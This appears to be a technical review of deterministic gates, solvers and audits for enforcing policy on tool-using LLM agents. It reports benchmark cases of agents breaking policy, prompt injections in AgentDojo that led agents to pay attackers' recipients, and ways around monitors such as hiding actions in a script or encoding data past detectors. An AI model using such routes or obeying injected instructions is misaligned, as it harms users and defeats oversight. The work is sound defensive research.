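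Winston and colleagues ran 50 tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. About half of the agent's write calls (the ones that change data) were invalid without the gate, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct writes with the gate, although overall task success rose slightly. Results were also more consistent. Requiring success in all four trials instead of one lowered the success rate by 26% with the gate and by 40% without it.

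Z3 was meant to enforce the policy, yet 29% of writes were still invalid. This may be partly because Winston and colleagues appear to compare the agent's writes with those that each task expects, and a write can be unnecessary without breaking the policy. They don't report how many of the remaining invalid writes did break it, or whether those violations came from the formulas or from GPT-4o's values, so the result doesn't establish how well the gate enforced the policy.

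Reddy and colleagues enforce constraints without a solver, using gates made of four short Python functions that read the proposed tool call and the database. On the airline tasks, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 trials in each condition. A larger repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. A gate can raise success by blocking forbidden writes, which often leave the database in the wrong final state. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so the operator would have had no warning.

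Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct, whereas another gate was right only 5% of the time. The gates also added little on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* found a similar benefit with its own airline gate. The gate refused 33 calls in 24 episodes, including 14 ineligible cancellations and eight compensation payments of the wrong amount. The share of episodes with a write the task didn't require fell by 19 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 30). Task success rose by 15 points.

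### Checking the whole history while the model writes

Many rules concern the sequence of calls. For example, the shop's agent must identify a customer before looking up an order. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer wanted to return a camera. The agent fetched the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer, even though the language-model judge DynaGuard was checking the agent's calls.

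Agent-C, the gate by Kamath and colleagues, can enforce this rule because it checks each call against the whole call history. For every call, the history records the tool, its arguments, the relevant database values just before the call, and the result. Before `get_order_details` can run, the history must contain a successful search for the customer's account, and the account found must own the order.

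In the specification language, `Forall` places a condition on every call to a tool. `Before` requires an earlier call, such as opening a file before reading it, and `After` requires a later one, such as closing the file. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the history, translates the history and the specification into logic, and uses Z3 to check whether they are satisfiable together, meaning that at least one continuation of the history would comply. It could not require every continuation to comply, because some later call could nearly always break a rule.

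With an open-weight model, Agent-C checks each tool call as the model generates it. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant database values and queries Z3. If the result is anything other than `sat`, including a timeout, Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again from where the call began. If the attempts run out, the model receives an error message.

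Commercial models don't give outsiders this much control, so Agent-C has to send them the whole prompt again after a refusal. Kamath and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with both approaches. It never broke the specification with either, but it completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks with deletion and 36.5% with repeated prompts. Deletion also used up to 54% fewer output tokens.

Kamath and colleagues prove by induction that a compliant history stays compliant, where "compliant" means that some continuation satisfies the specification. The empty history is compliant unless the specification contradicts itself, in which case no history can comply. Now suppose that the history is compliant at some point in the episode. It can change in three ways:

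- **Agent-C adds a call.** Either Z3 has already confirmed that the longer history is compliant, or the call is the harmless one that records an error, which no specification mentions.
- **A tool returns a result.** The result arrives after the check, so it could in principle break a rule. Agent-C prevents this by not letting a specification place conditions on the result of the current call or a later one.
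- **The episode ends.** Agent-C marks the ending as safe only if Z3 confirms that the history satisfies the specification with no further calls.

Each of these changes leaves the history compliant, so it remains compliant after any number of steps.

The theorem covers only episodes that end safely. Suppose the agent opens a file and stops without closing it. Every call passed its check because the agent could still have closed the file later. Agent-C ends the episode with an error, so the theorem still holds, but the file is still open.

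Conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 77.4% figure represents 154 compliant episodes out of 199, pooled over 165 ordinary tasks and 34 adversarial ones, so it depends on how many adversarial tasks the benchmark contains.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with DynaGuard and with AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks calls against fixed rules. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the results on ordinary tasks were:

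| Guardrail | Retail: kept the policy | Retail: also completed the task | Airline: kept the policy | Airline: also completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec's checks are deterministic too, but about a fifth of its airline episodes broke the policy. Its rules cannot refer to the state of the tools' data, and it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancellations. A deterministic gate enforces only what its specification language can express. Agent-C's stricter enforcement may have prevented it from completing some airline tasks, since AgentSpec completed slightly more of them. Agent-C also took 480 seconds on an average ordinary task, compared with 333 without a guardrail.

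### Verifying a plan before it runs

Agent-C blocks a forbidden call only when the agent proposes it. By then, earlier calls may have made the task impossible to finish. Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, tries to avoid this by having the agent write a plan and verifying it before any tool runs.

A plan is a flowchart in which each step calls a tool or chooses a branch. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the agent first checks that the customer has not flown part of the trip. The agent's plan is to look up the booking, calculate its age and cancel if it is no more than 24 hours old, without checking whether any part of the trip has been flown.

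Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. Dafny follows every path through the flowchart and works out what must be true at each step, given the branch conditions and each tool's guaranteed results. It checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan never reaches a dead end, and that every path complies with the policy.

For the policy check, the translation logs the calls along each path. At the end of a path, every cancellation in the log must come after a check on the same booking that found no flown segments. The faulty plan's log has no such check, so verification fails. The agent receives the error and has up to eight retries to repair its plan.

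A successful verification covers every booking age and every tool result that matches the tools' descriptions, but it covers only the plan, which the agent can depart from. He et al. measured how much each part of Soteria contributed to success on 50 airline tasks, where success means completing the task without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
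|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With Dafny verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the run-time monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Plan verification removed only three violations for each model, leaving 10 and 24. Some plans still fail after all the retries, and Soteria then uses the best partly verified plan. Sub-plans, ready-made procedures for common jobs such as refunds, raised the number of GPT-5.4-mini plans that passed from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. Twelve violations remained even with sub-plans, so most of them probably came from the agent departing from its plan.

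The monitor stops these departures without a solver. It adds the proposed call to the log of actual calls, checks the log against the specifications and blocks the call if it would break one. All the values are known by then, so the check takes negligible time. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, Soteria aborts the episode, because its verification relied on that description.

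Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls that the plan lists for the current step. If a customer wanted to cancel one booking and look up another, strict mode could block the lookup, even though it breaks no rule and the normal mode would allow it.

Each of the four baselines that He and colleagues tested violated at least one specification. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, Soteria succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 56% for AgentSpec, the best baseline. Soteria cost $0.80 per task and AgentSpec $0.34. In five further runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria succeeded 50.8% of the time and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. Unlike Soteria's evaluation, *NOMOS* (2026) scores gated runs against a separate set of hand-written rules, which can also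 expose errors in the gate's own specification.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

The idea of stopping a program just before it breaks a rule is older than language models. Ray traces it to Schneider, who found in 2000 that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied a related idea, shielding, to machine-learning systems that choose actions. A shield checks each action before it takes effect. It normally relies on a simplified model of the environment and on predicates that a program can evaluate reliably. Shielding suits language-model agents less well because their calls contain an unlimited variety of names and amounts, and because some predicates, such as whether an email contains personal data, need a fallible judge.

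Ray first assumes that every predicate is correct, setting aside the fallible judges. Under this assumption, a good gate must never let a violation through and must never block or alter a call in a sequence that complies. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked every call would count as a success.

Ray proves that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property that allows at least one sequence of calls, and the gate can recognise every permitted history. When these conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks exactly the calls that would make it forbidden. Only such a call can break a safety property, so the gate prevents every violation.

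If the rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of calls breaks it even though the agent could still have complied after each call. No single call justifies a refusal, so the gate has to allow them all.

A gate can enforce "never pay an unlisted account", which is a safety property, by looking up the account and refusing the payment if it is not on the list. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which is not a safety property, because it has to decide before each call. If it allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't reverse the payment. If it refuses, it blocks the first call of a sequence that might have complied. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule.

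An organisation can often replace a rule that a gate cannot enforce with one that it can. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property. So is "the next call after a payment must be its confirmation", which the gate can enforce by blocking every other call until the agent confirms the payment. But the agent could still stop after the payment and leave it unconfirmed.

How much a gate must store about earlier events depends on the constraint. It needs no record of earlier calls to enforce a list of approved accounts. To enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", it needs to store only whether the user has revoked access. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient requires a daily running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot influence.

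### Whether a rule can ever fire

Someone who writes a long rule set may want to check that it can block something, because a rule set that forbids nothing probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero.

The proof uses the fact that two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. One can therefore write a rule set that simulates a program with its counters and blocks a call only if the program halts. A method for deciding whether such a rule set can ever block a call would then decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. This doesn't make the rules hard to enforce, because at run time the gate only has to update its counters for the next call.

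Caps and revocations don't have this problem. Suppose a customer may receive at most $500 in refunds a day, and the shop counts in whole dollars. Because the total only goes up and the cap is fixed, the exact total no longer matters once it passes $500. That leaves 502 cases to consider, from $0 to $500 plus "over the limit". Every customer has the same cap and a separate total, so checking one customer covers them all. A revocation adds only two cases, before and after.

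A program can search a finite number of cases. Ray shows that the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule set, though the search may still take a long time. The result applies only when each counter is compared with a fixed number. The rule "A customer's total refunds may not exceed their total payments" compares two counters with each other, so the result doesn't cover it, even though both totals only go up. Two rising counters compared this way can act like one counter that also falls.

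### Solvers, random tests and model judges on the same rules

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares a solver with other ways of finding violations. Its benchmark, CIV-Bench, contains 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property, such as "a sign of self-harm always leads to escalation". In 612 of them, some input or sequence of events breaks the property. Some violations can occur in a single medical visit, while others require a particular series of visits.

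The study compared Z3 with two language-model judges and with 1,000 random tests of each rule set:

| Method | Violations found, of 612 | Unsafe rule sets passed as safe | False alarms, of 220 safe rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0 |
| Leading commercial model | 612 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 6 | 11 |
| Random tests | 569 | 43 | 0 |

A program found the correct answers without a solver, by trying every input or exploring every state that a sequence of events could reach. It then replayed each violation to confirm it. This makes them trustworthy, but every rule set had to be small enough to search completely. Exhaustive search would have scored as well as Z3, so Z3's perfect score is little evidence of how it would perform on much larger rule sets.

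The random tests often missed violations that required many conditions to hold at once. They found every violation that needed up to four conditions, but only 56.5% of those that needed six and 35.7% of those that needed twelve. If a violation needs six conditions, and each holds independently in a third of random inputs, the violation occurs in one input out of 729, and 1,000 tests miss it about 25% of the time.

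A thousand tests with no violations would still support the correct claim that at most 0.3% of random inputs break the property, since one in 729 is only about 0.14%. The mistake in the 43 cases was calling the rule set safe, because that is a claim about every input.

The commercial model found all 612 violations. If these were independent samples, its miss rate on violations of this kind would be at most 0.5%, with 95% confidence. It took 5.9 seconds per rule set, compared with 3 milliseconds for Z3, but the difference hardly matters for a check that an organisation runs once. A more important difference is that Z3 can prove that a new rule set has no violations, provided that the rules are translated into logic correctly, whereas the model has some unknown chance of being wrong. Three physicians did worse than both the model and Z3, finding 16 of 20 violations by majority vote on a subset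 of 30 rule sets.

The study also translated three published medical guidelines. One requires urgent treatment if either of two blood pressure readings is too high. Z3 proved that every such patient would get treatment under the correct translation. When the translation required both readings to be too high, Z3 returned an example of a patient who would go untreated.

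## Finding what an enforced constraint leaves uncovered

A gate can work exactly as designed while the shop's agent still breaks the refund rule, because the enforced claim covers only the specification, and only while its assumptions hold. An auditor looking for the gaps has six things to confirm, in this order:

1. The specification matches the written rule.
2. The predicates are true whenever the gate treats them as true.
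3. Every route to the effect (here, sending money) passes through the gate.
4. The tools behave as the specification assumes.
5. The gate blocks the call if the solver times out or crashes.
6. The checking code is correct.

The order matters because a proof that the code is correct is worth little if the specification leaves out the rule.

### What one gate let through

*NOMOS* provides the fullest evidence on the first step. In this study, a language model reads a written policy and proposes rules for a gate. Each rule specifies the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed list. It either forbids a call while the condition holds or blocks the call until the condition holds. The model does this five times. A short program then checks each candidate rule against the tools' definitions, without using a solver or a language model, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in most of the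 runs.

Many of the candidates named real tools but could not have worked as intended:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Guards "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for a condition that no tool can bring about | 5 | 0 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
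| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The last kind of defect would have made every retail tool unusable. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The program repaired the rule by removing those two tools from its list. After the program repaired or rejected faulty rules and merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. The study also processed a separate set of candidates with all the checks switched off, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

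The study counted violations by replaying a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, over the transcripts. The agent, an open model called Gemma-4-26B, ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the gate. The count covers only write calls.

| | Writes executed | Violations | Share of writes | Violations per 100 conversations |
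|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 94 |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 1.2 |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 41 |
| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 8.8 |

On the airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 attempts, and the agent executed a third as many writes as before. Because there were fewer writes, the violation rate fell more per conversation (78-fold) than per write (26-fold).

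The gate is deterministic, but violations remain because its rules differ from those the study uses to count violations. The gate always allows a call that breaks only clauses its rules leave out. All three airline violations broke a clause about baggage charges. Of the 40 retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one of which covers refunds. Another five broke a requirement to look up the order first, which was also missing from the gate's rules. The other 14 broke the confirmation rule. The gate had that rule but didn't apply it to the tool that changes a customer's address, and 13 of the 14 violations involved that tool.

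The airline result of 3 violations in 116 calls gives an exact 95% upper bound of 6.5%, two and a half times the observed rate. This bound assumes the calls are independent, but several may come from the same conversation. If a customer's first baggage change carries the wrong charge, the second probably will too. The conversations are also repeated runs of only 50 tasks. If this clustering doubled the variance of the estimated rate (a design effect of 2), the bound would rise to about 9%. A more cautious calculation counts tasks instead of calls. At most 3 of the 50 tasks had a violation in any of their five runs, so the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks is at most 14.8%.

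The study repeated the airline test with another model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the same ten rules. Violations fell from 359 of 413 writes to 2 of 28. The observed rate is 7.1%, but with so few writes the upper bound is about 21%.

A residual rate of this kind is also a poor guide to next month's rate, because the gaps are fixed and the rate depends on how often customers' requests fall into one. A fraudster who finds the gap left by the missing refund rule can use it every time until the shop adds the rule, which should stop those violations.

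### Scoring a gate against its own specification

If the study had counted violations using the gate's own rules, any working gate would have scored 100%, even one with an empty specification, which no call can violate. This kind of score can reveal a bug in the software, but not whether the specification matches the policy.

Soteria's perfect score depends on its specifications being correct and complete. He et al. had validated them by hand and gone through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark, but they still had to correct some specifications and add missing ones while auditing the results.

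In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) added deterministic checks to agents on three benchmarks. They explain that the checks prevent violations of the encoded rules by construction, so they don't present the absence of such violations as a discovery. They measured violations only with blocking turned off, when the checks recorded forbidden calls but let them through. One of the benchmarks, CAR-bench, tests an in-car voice assistant and has its own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on a language-model judge. With the checks enforced, compliance on that measure rose from 83% to 97% of 100 tasks. The remaining 3% may come from rules that the checks could not cover or from mistakes by the judge, and a score based on the checks alone would have shown neither.

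A separate checker can share the gate's mistakes. The hand-written retail rules in *NOMOS* at first covered only part of the refund clause, so they missed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. Correcting this clause and one other raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

The airline policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin but not flights. The gate's rule and the checker's rule both blocked any change to a basic economy booking. The checker marked all 228 of the gate's refusals as correct, including refusals of cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

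The study found some of these errors by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judge a sample of calls. The model and the checker agreed on only 51.6% of the calls. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were factual errors by the model and three were violations that the checker had missed. Another 43 came from ambiguous wording, which left unclear, for example, whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. If it does, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the rates with the gate are 2.6% and 5.3%.

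At the shop, someone who hasn't seen the specification should score a sample of transcripts against the policy's own wording. The sample has to include calls that the checker passed, because the violations it missed are among them. When two scorers disagree, the shop should use the order record to decide who is right, where possible.

### Rules that resist formal statement

Some written rules never become specifications. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no policy, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, without defining the word. Only seven stated verifiable requirements.

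The study's estimate that deterministic checks can enforce 74% of requirements comes from only three of the 80 benchmarks. It counted only the policy sentences that were requirements for the agent. Checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy of its own, so language models wrote one for the study. The 74% is therefore a rough guide to what a company might find in its own policy.

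Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as comparing a tool's arguments with a database record. The 33 others fell mainly into four groups:

- rules about tone, such as staying neutral
- bans on giving information that no tool or user supplied
- instructions to follow a procedure in a set order
- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks

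An organisation can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a gate can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The gate can enforce this rule perfectly, but it is not equivalent to the original. The tool stays blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay", and it unlocks if a customer types only "compensation" to ask what the word means.

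Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, list 43 requirements in the same airline policy and find that 29 depend on the conversation or on the results of earlier tool calls. This result seems much less favourable, but their argument is against gates that check only the proposed call. Such a gate must get one of two cases wrong if the identical booking call can follow either a "yes" or a "no" from the customer. A gate that keeps a history or looks up the booking itself can handle many of the 29. Hong and colleagues also count a confirmation button shown by the software as an enforceable check, and the button takes the decision away from the language model.

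### Testing a specification before use

A rule may be missing, too strict or unable to trigger, and a different test finds each of these faults. To find missing rules, the shop can list every clause of the policy beside the specification that covers it, and mark the clauses that no specification covers.

Replaying the gate over past conversations can reveal rules that are too strict. *NOMOS* includes a telecom policy that tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should request it. The rule passed every structural check, but in a replay of successful recorded conversations it refused 47 of 49 payment requests, which exposed the error.

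A rule that can't fire is harder to notice, because it looks like a rule nobody has tried to break. One rule in the study was meant to stop messages to recipients the user hadn't named. It checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. The study found rules with this fault in three office settings, where attacks succeeded in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of tests. After a new check repaired these rules, the rates were 0%, 0.7% and 0%, although the study had also recompiled the policy in two of the settings. The shop can find such faults by sending the gate one forbidden call for every combination of rule and tool.

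Long specifications also need a check on how their rules interact. The policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions. Users write a short statement of what the whole policy should guarantee, such as that secret data never reaches the agent. A language model then tries to prove in Lean that the policy guarantees this for call sequences of any length. Lean checks the proof, so an error by the model can't produce a false guarantee. A person still has to judge whether the short statement captures what the organisation wants, but the statement is much easier to read than 24 rules.

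### Predicates that are wrong

A correct specification can still fail if some of the information it relies on is wrong. Some of this information, such as the original payment method, comes from records. The auditor can check a sample of it against an independent source, such as the card company's statement. Other information comes from a program's or a model's interpretation of text, and is wrong more often.

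*NOMOS* gives several examples from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. For the banking tasks, the compiler produced a rule that blocks any change the user didn't request. The gate treats a payment as requested if the user has named the recipient or has dealt with them before. With Gemma as the agent, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's own account, but in 8 of 288 tests the agent sent the money an attacker had asked for to somebody in the user's transaction history. With Llama, this happened in 11 of 140 tests. In one of them, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent $40,000 in four payments. The gate's predicate was true each time, even though the user hadn't requested the payments.

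In another test, the gate let the agent delete files 1 and 2 because those numbers appeared in the user's request, where they only numbered a list. According to the study, an attacker could also become a known counterparty by sending the user a small payment. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so its results don't show how well this attack would work.

Predicates about the meaning of a message are the hardest to check. Suppose the shop adds the rule "never email personal data to an outside address". No database field records whether an email contains personal data, so the gate has to rely on a detector. Say the agent sends 10,000 outside emails a month and 100 of them contain personal data. A detector that catches 95% of those 100 lets five through. If it also flags 2% of the harmless emails, the gate blocks 198 of them, and only about a third of all blocked emails contain personal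 data.

The shop enforces the rule that no email flagged by the detector goes out, but five leaks can still occur in a month if the detector misses them. The shop could measure the detector's miss rate and put a confidence bound on it, but the bound would apply only to emails like those in the test. Someone trying to get data out could spell out the digits of a card number or encode the text until the detector misses it.

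Searching for keywords is no safer. Kang and colleagues note that one formal version of the airline policy decides what a customer has said by looking for words from a list, which fails when the customer uses other words. Their own system gives the whole conversation to a language model. When they removed the conversation from the model's input, none of the 104 runs that needed a permitted change succeeded, compared with 26% when the model could read it. Even with the conversation, the model can still judge wrongly.

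The shop can sometimes avoid the difficult job of judging what an email contains by having the gate check whether the user named its recipient. In one AgentDojo attack, the agent tries to leak data in the memo of a $0 transfer. The *NOMOS* gate blocks the transfer without reading the memo, because the recipient is unknown. This check is more reliable than a detector, but it would allow the same memo to go to a known recipient.

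### Routes around the gate

Complete mediation is the security requirement that every access pass through a check. This is difficult to enforce when an agent can run programs. *VIGIL* (2026), which tests a monitor for agents' actions, describes a policy that requires an integrity check between writing a file and deleting it. The agent put the write and the deletion in a script. The monitor detected only the call to run the script, not the actions inside it, so it missed the violation.

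The most reliable remedy is to put the check in the system that carries out the action. If the shop's payment service refuses refunds to forbidden accounts, it will block them whether the request comes from a script, a new tool or a second agent. Hong and colleagues found that benchmark tools often lack even basic checks of this kind. For example, their airline tools would cancel a flight that had already flown, and the only safeguard was the agent's prompt.

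If the gate has to stay between the agent and its tools, the auditor should confirm that only the gate holds the credentials for the payment service. The auditor can then try to send a refund from the agent's terminal, a script and any other program the agent can start. Each attempt should fail. Somebody has to repeat these tests whenever the agent gets a new tool.

An agent can cause some effects through its reply alone, which leaves a gate on tool calls nothing to block. In four of the five successful attacks on the gated agent in AgentDojo's travel tasks, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel, and the agent did so in its reply. A shop's agent could promise a refund to a PayPal account without calling the refund tool, and the shop may have to honour the promise. In 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

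### Tools that behave unexpectedly

The gate approves a call based on what the tool is supposed to do. Soteria stops the episode if a tool's result contradicts its description, but by then the tool has already acted.

Timeouts are a common case. Suppose the refund tool sends $80 and the connection drops before it can report success. The agent sees an error and tries again. Both calls go to the original card, so both satisfy the refund rule, and the customer receives $160. A daily cap on refunds wouldn't help if the gate counted only calls that reported success.

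The gate in *NOMOS* allows only one attempt per customer confirmation. In one airline conversation, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's second try. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it passed the case to a human instead. A payment service can prevent duplicate refunds with less disruption if it accepts a unique reference with each refund and ignores repeats.

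To check this step, the auditor can run every tool in a copy of the real system and compare each tool's effects with the description. The test should include partial failures, duplicate requests and cases of an order changing after the check but before the refund.

### When the solver gives no answer

A gate needs a rule for cases it can't decide. Agent-C refuses the call if its solver times out, whereas the Python gates that Reddy and colleagues tested allow the call if they crash. An auditor shouldn't rely on the documentation for this behavior, since it is easy to test. The auditor can stop the solver, set its time limit to a millisecond or cut the database connection, then propose both a permitted and a forbidden refund and check that neither executes.

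Constraints also need to be tested with missing facts. In *NOMOS*, a rule that blocks a call until a condition holds also blocks it when the fact is missing, but a rule that forbids a call while a condition holds lets it through. Nine of the ten airline rules and four of the five retail rules are of the second kind, so whether a failed lookup is safe depends on how each condition is worded. For example, "block if the payment method is not known to be permitted" is safe, but "block if the payment method is known to be forbidden" is not.

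Refusing every unclear case could mean that a customer whose order has hundreds of items never gets a refund, because the solver might run out of time on every attempt. The shop should log timeouts separately from ordinary refusals and send the timed-out cases to a person.

### Errors in the checking code

Formal proofs don't remove all bugs from the software around them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three server systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proof relied on an assumption about files, networks or other software. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit for testing these boundaries that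 could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Proofs help with the code they cover. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used random programs to find more than 325 bugs in compilers. They found optimisation bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof.

Solvers have bugs too. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, combined formulas with known answers into new formulas whose answers were also known. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs in the parts of Z3 and CVC4 that handle arithmetic and strings. Of these, 29 could make the solver give a wrong answer. The developers had fixed 41 of the 45 before publication. If a gate uses Z3 to check whether a refund can break the rule, and Z3 wrongly returns `unsat`, the gate lets the forbidden refund through.

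One response is to have the solver produce a proof that a much smaller program can check, as cvc5, the successor to CVC4, can do. Another is to compare two implementations. Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, has a simple version written for proofs and a fast one for actual use, and its developers run both on millions of random inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed 4 bugs and the random testing another 21.

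The refund rule is small enough for the shop to do something similar in an afternoon. It can write the rule as a plain function, run it alongside the solver and block the call if the two disagree. The shop should also check the gate's log against the rules from time to time. One of the 40 retail violations in *NOMOS* was a call that the running gate had allowed, although the same rules blocked it in a replay of the conversation.

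### Legitimate calls that the gate blocks

An audit that looks only for missed violations will favour a gate that refuses too much. To measure over-blocking, *NOMOS* ran AgentDojo's four sets of tasks without attacks and compared how many the agent completed. AgentDojo has no written policies, so *NOMOS* wrote a one-page policy for each set.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded: no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed: no gate | With gate |
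|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office files and email | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The banking figures come from 16 tasks run three times each, so the drop from 79.2% to 70.8% is a difference of four runs out of 48. The 95% interval for the change goes from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so the result is compatible with either no loss or a large one. The gate refused a legitimate payment only twice, both times for a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, so some of the difference is probably chance. The authors had also revised the banking policy after an earlier version blocked too many ordinary tasks, which makes the 70.8% somewhat favourable to the gate.

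The loss on Slack is far too large to be due to chance. The Slack tasks often require the agent to open a link or message a person it finds while reading, for instance to summarise an article a colleague has posted. The attacks involve the same kind of action. A rule that allows only links and people the user has named blocks both, and the gate has no other information to tell them apart.

Customer-service results also vary. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of automatically generated Python checks, on 26 airline tasks that require a permitted change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 of the tasks in all four trials without the checks and 5 with them. When Hong and colleagues tested their own checks, task success rose on all three benchmarks, though the rise on the airline tasks could have been due to chance. They suggest that a clear error message lets the agent try again to find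 a permitted solution.

The shop can estimate what wrongful refusals would cost it by first having the gate record refusals without enforcing them, and having a reviewer judge each one. Suppose the gate would wrongly refuse 0.5% of 100,000 monthly conversations, and each mistake costs $6 in staff time to fix, for a total of $3,000 a month. At $80 per forbidden refund, the gate would have to prevent 38 of them a month to cover that cost.

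## Combining an enforced constraint with a measured rate

The simplest way to combine a gate with testing is to switch the gate on, run test conversations and count the violations that still get through. If 300 conversations are clean, the residual rate is at most 1%. An agent with no gate would get the same bound from 300 clean conversations, because the count doesn't use what the shop knows about how the gate works. Four constructions use that knowledge but require further assumptions.

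### A gate certified from logs

Harm often takes more than one tool call. An agent might give itself write access with one call and overwrite a production file with the next. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds a gate for such cases from ordinary logs and bounds the probability that an episode ends in harm.

The method first replaces the transcript with a few predicates. In a simulated file system, these record whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write access, has obtained confirmation and has issued a destructive call. Each combination of predicate values is a state. Some states are unsafe, and the system never leaves one after entering it. Every tool call moves the system to a next state with some probability, and the agent can always halt safely by handing the task to a person.

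The method assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the call, not on the rest of the transcript (the Markov assumption). It also assumes that the environment responds to a call the same way whichever agent makes it.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them. For each pair of a state and a call, they count how often each next state followed in the logs. They then consider every distribution within a certain distance of the observed one. With n observations of a pair, k possible next states, R pairs to estimate and a permitted error δ for all of them together, the distance is

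β = √[(2/n) × ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)]

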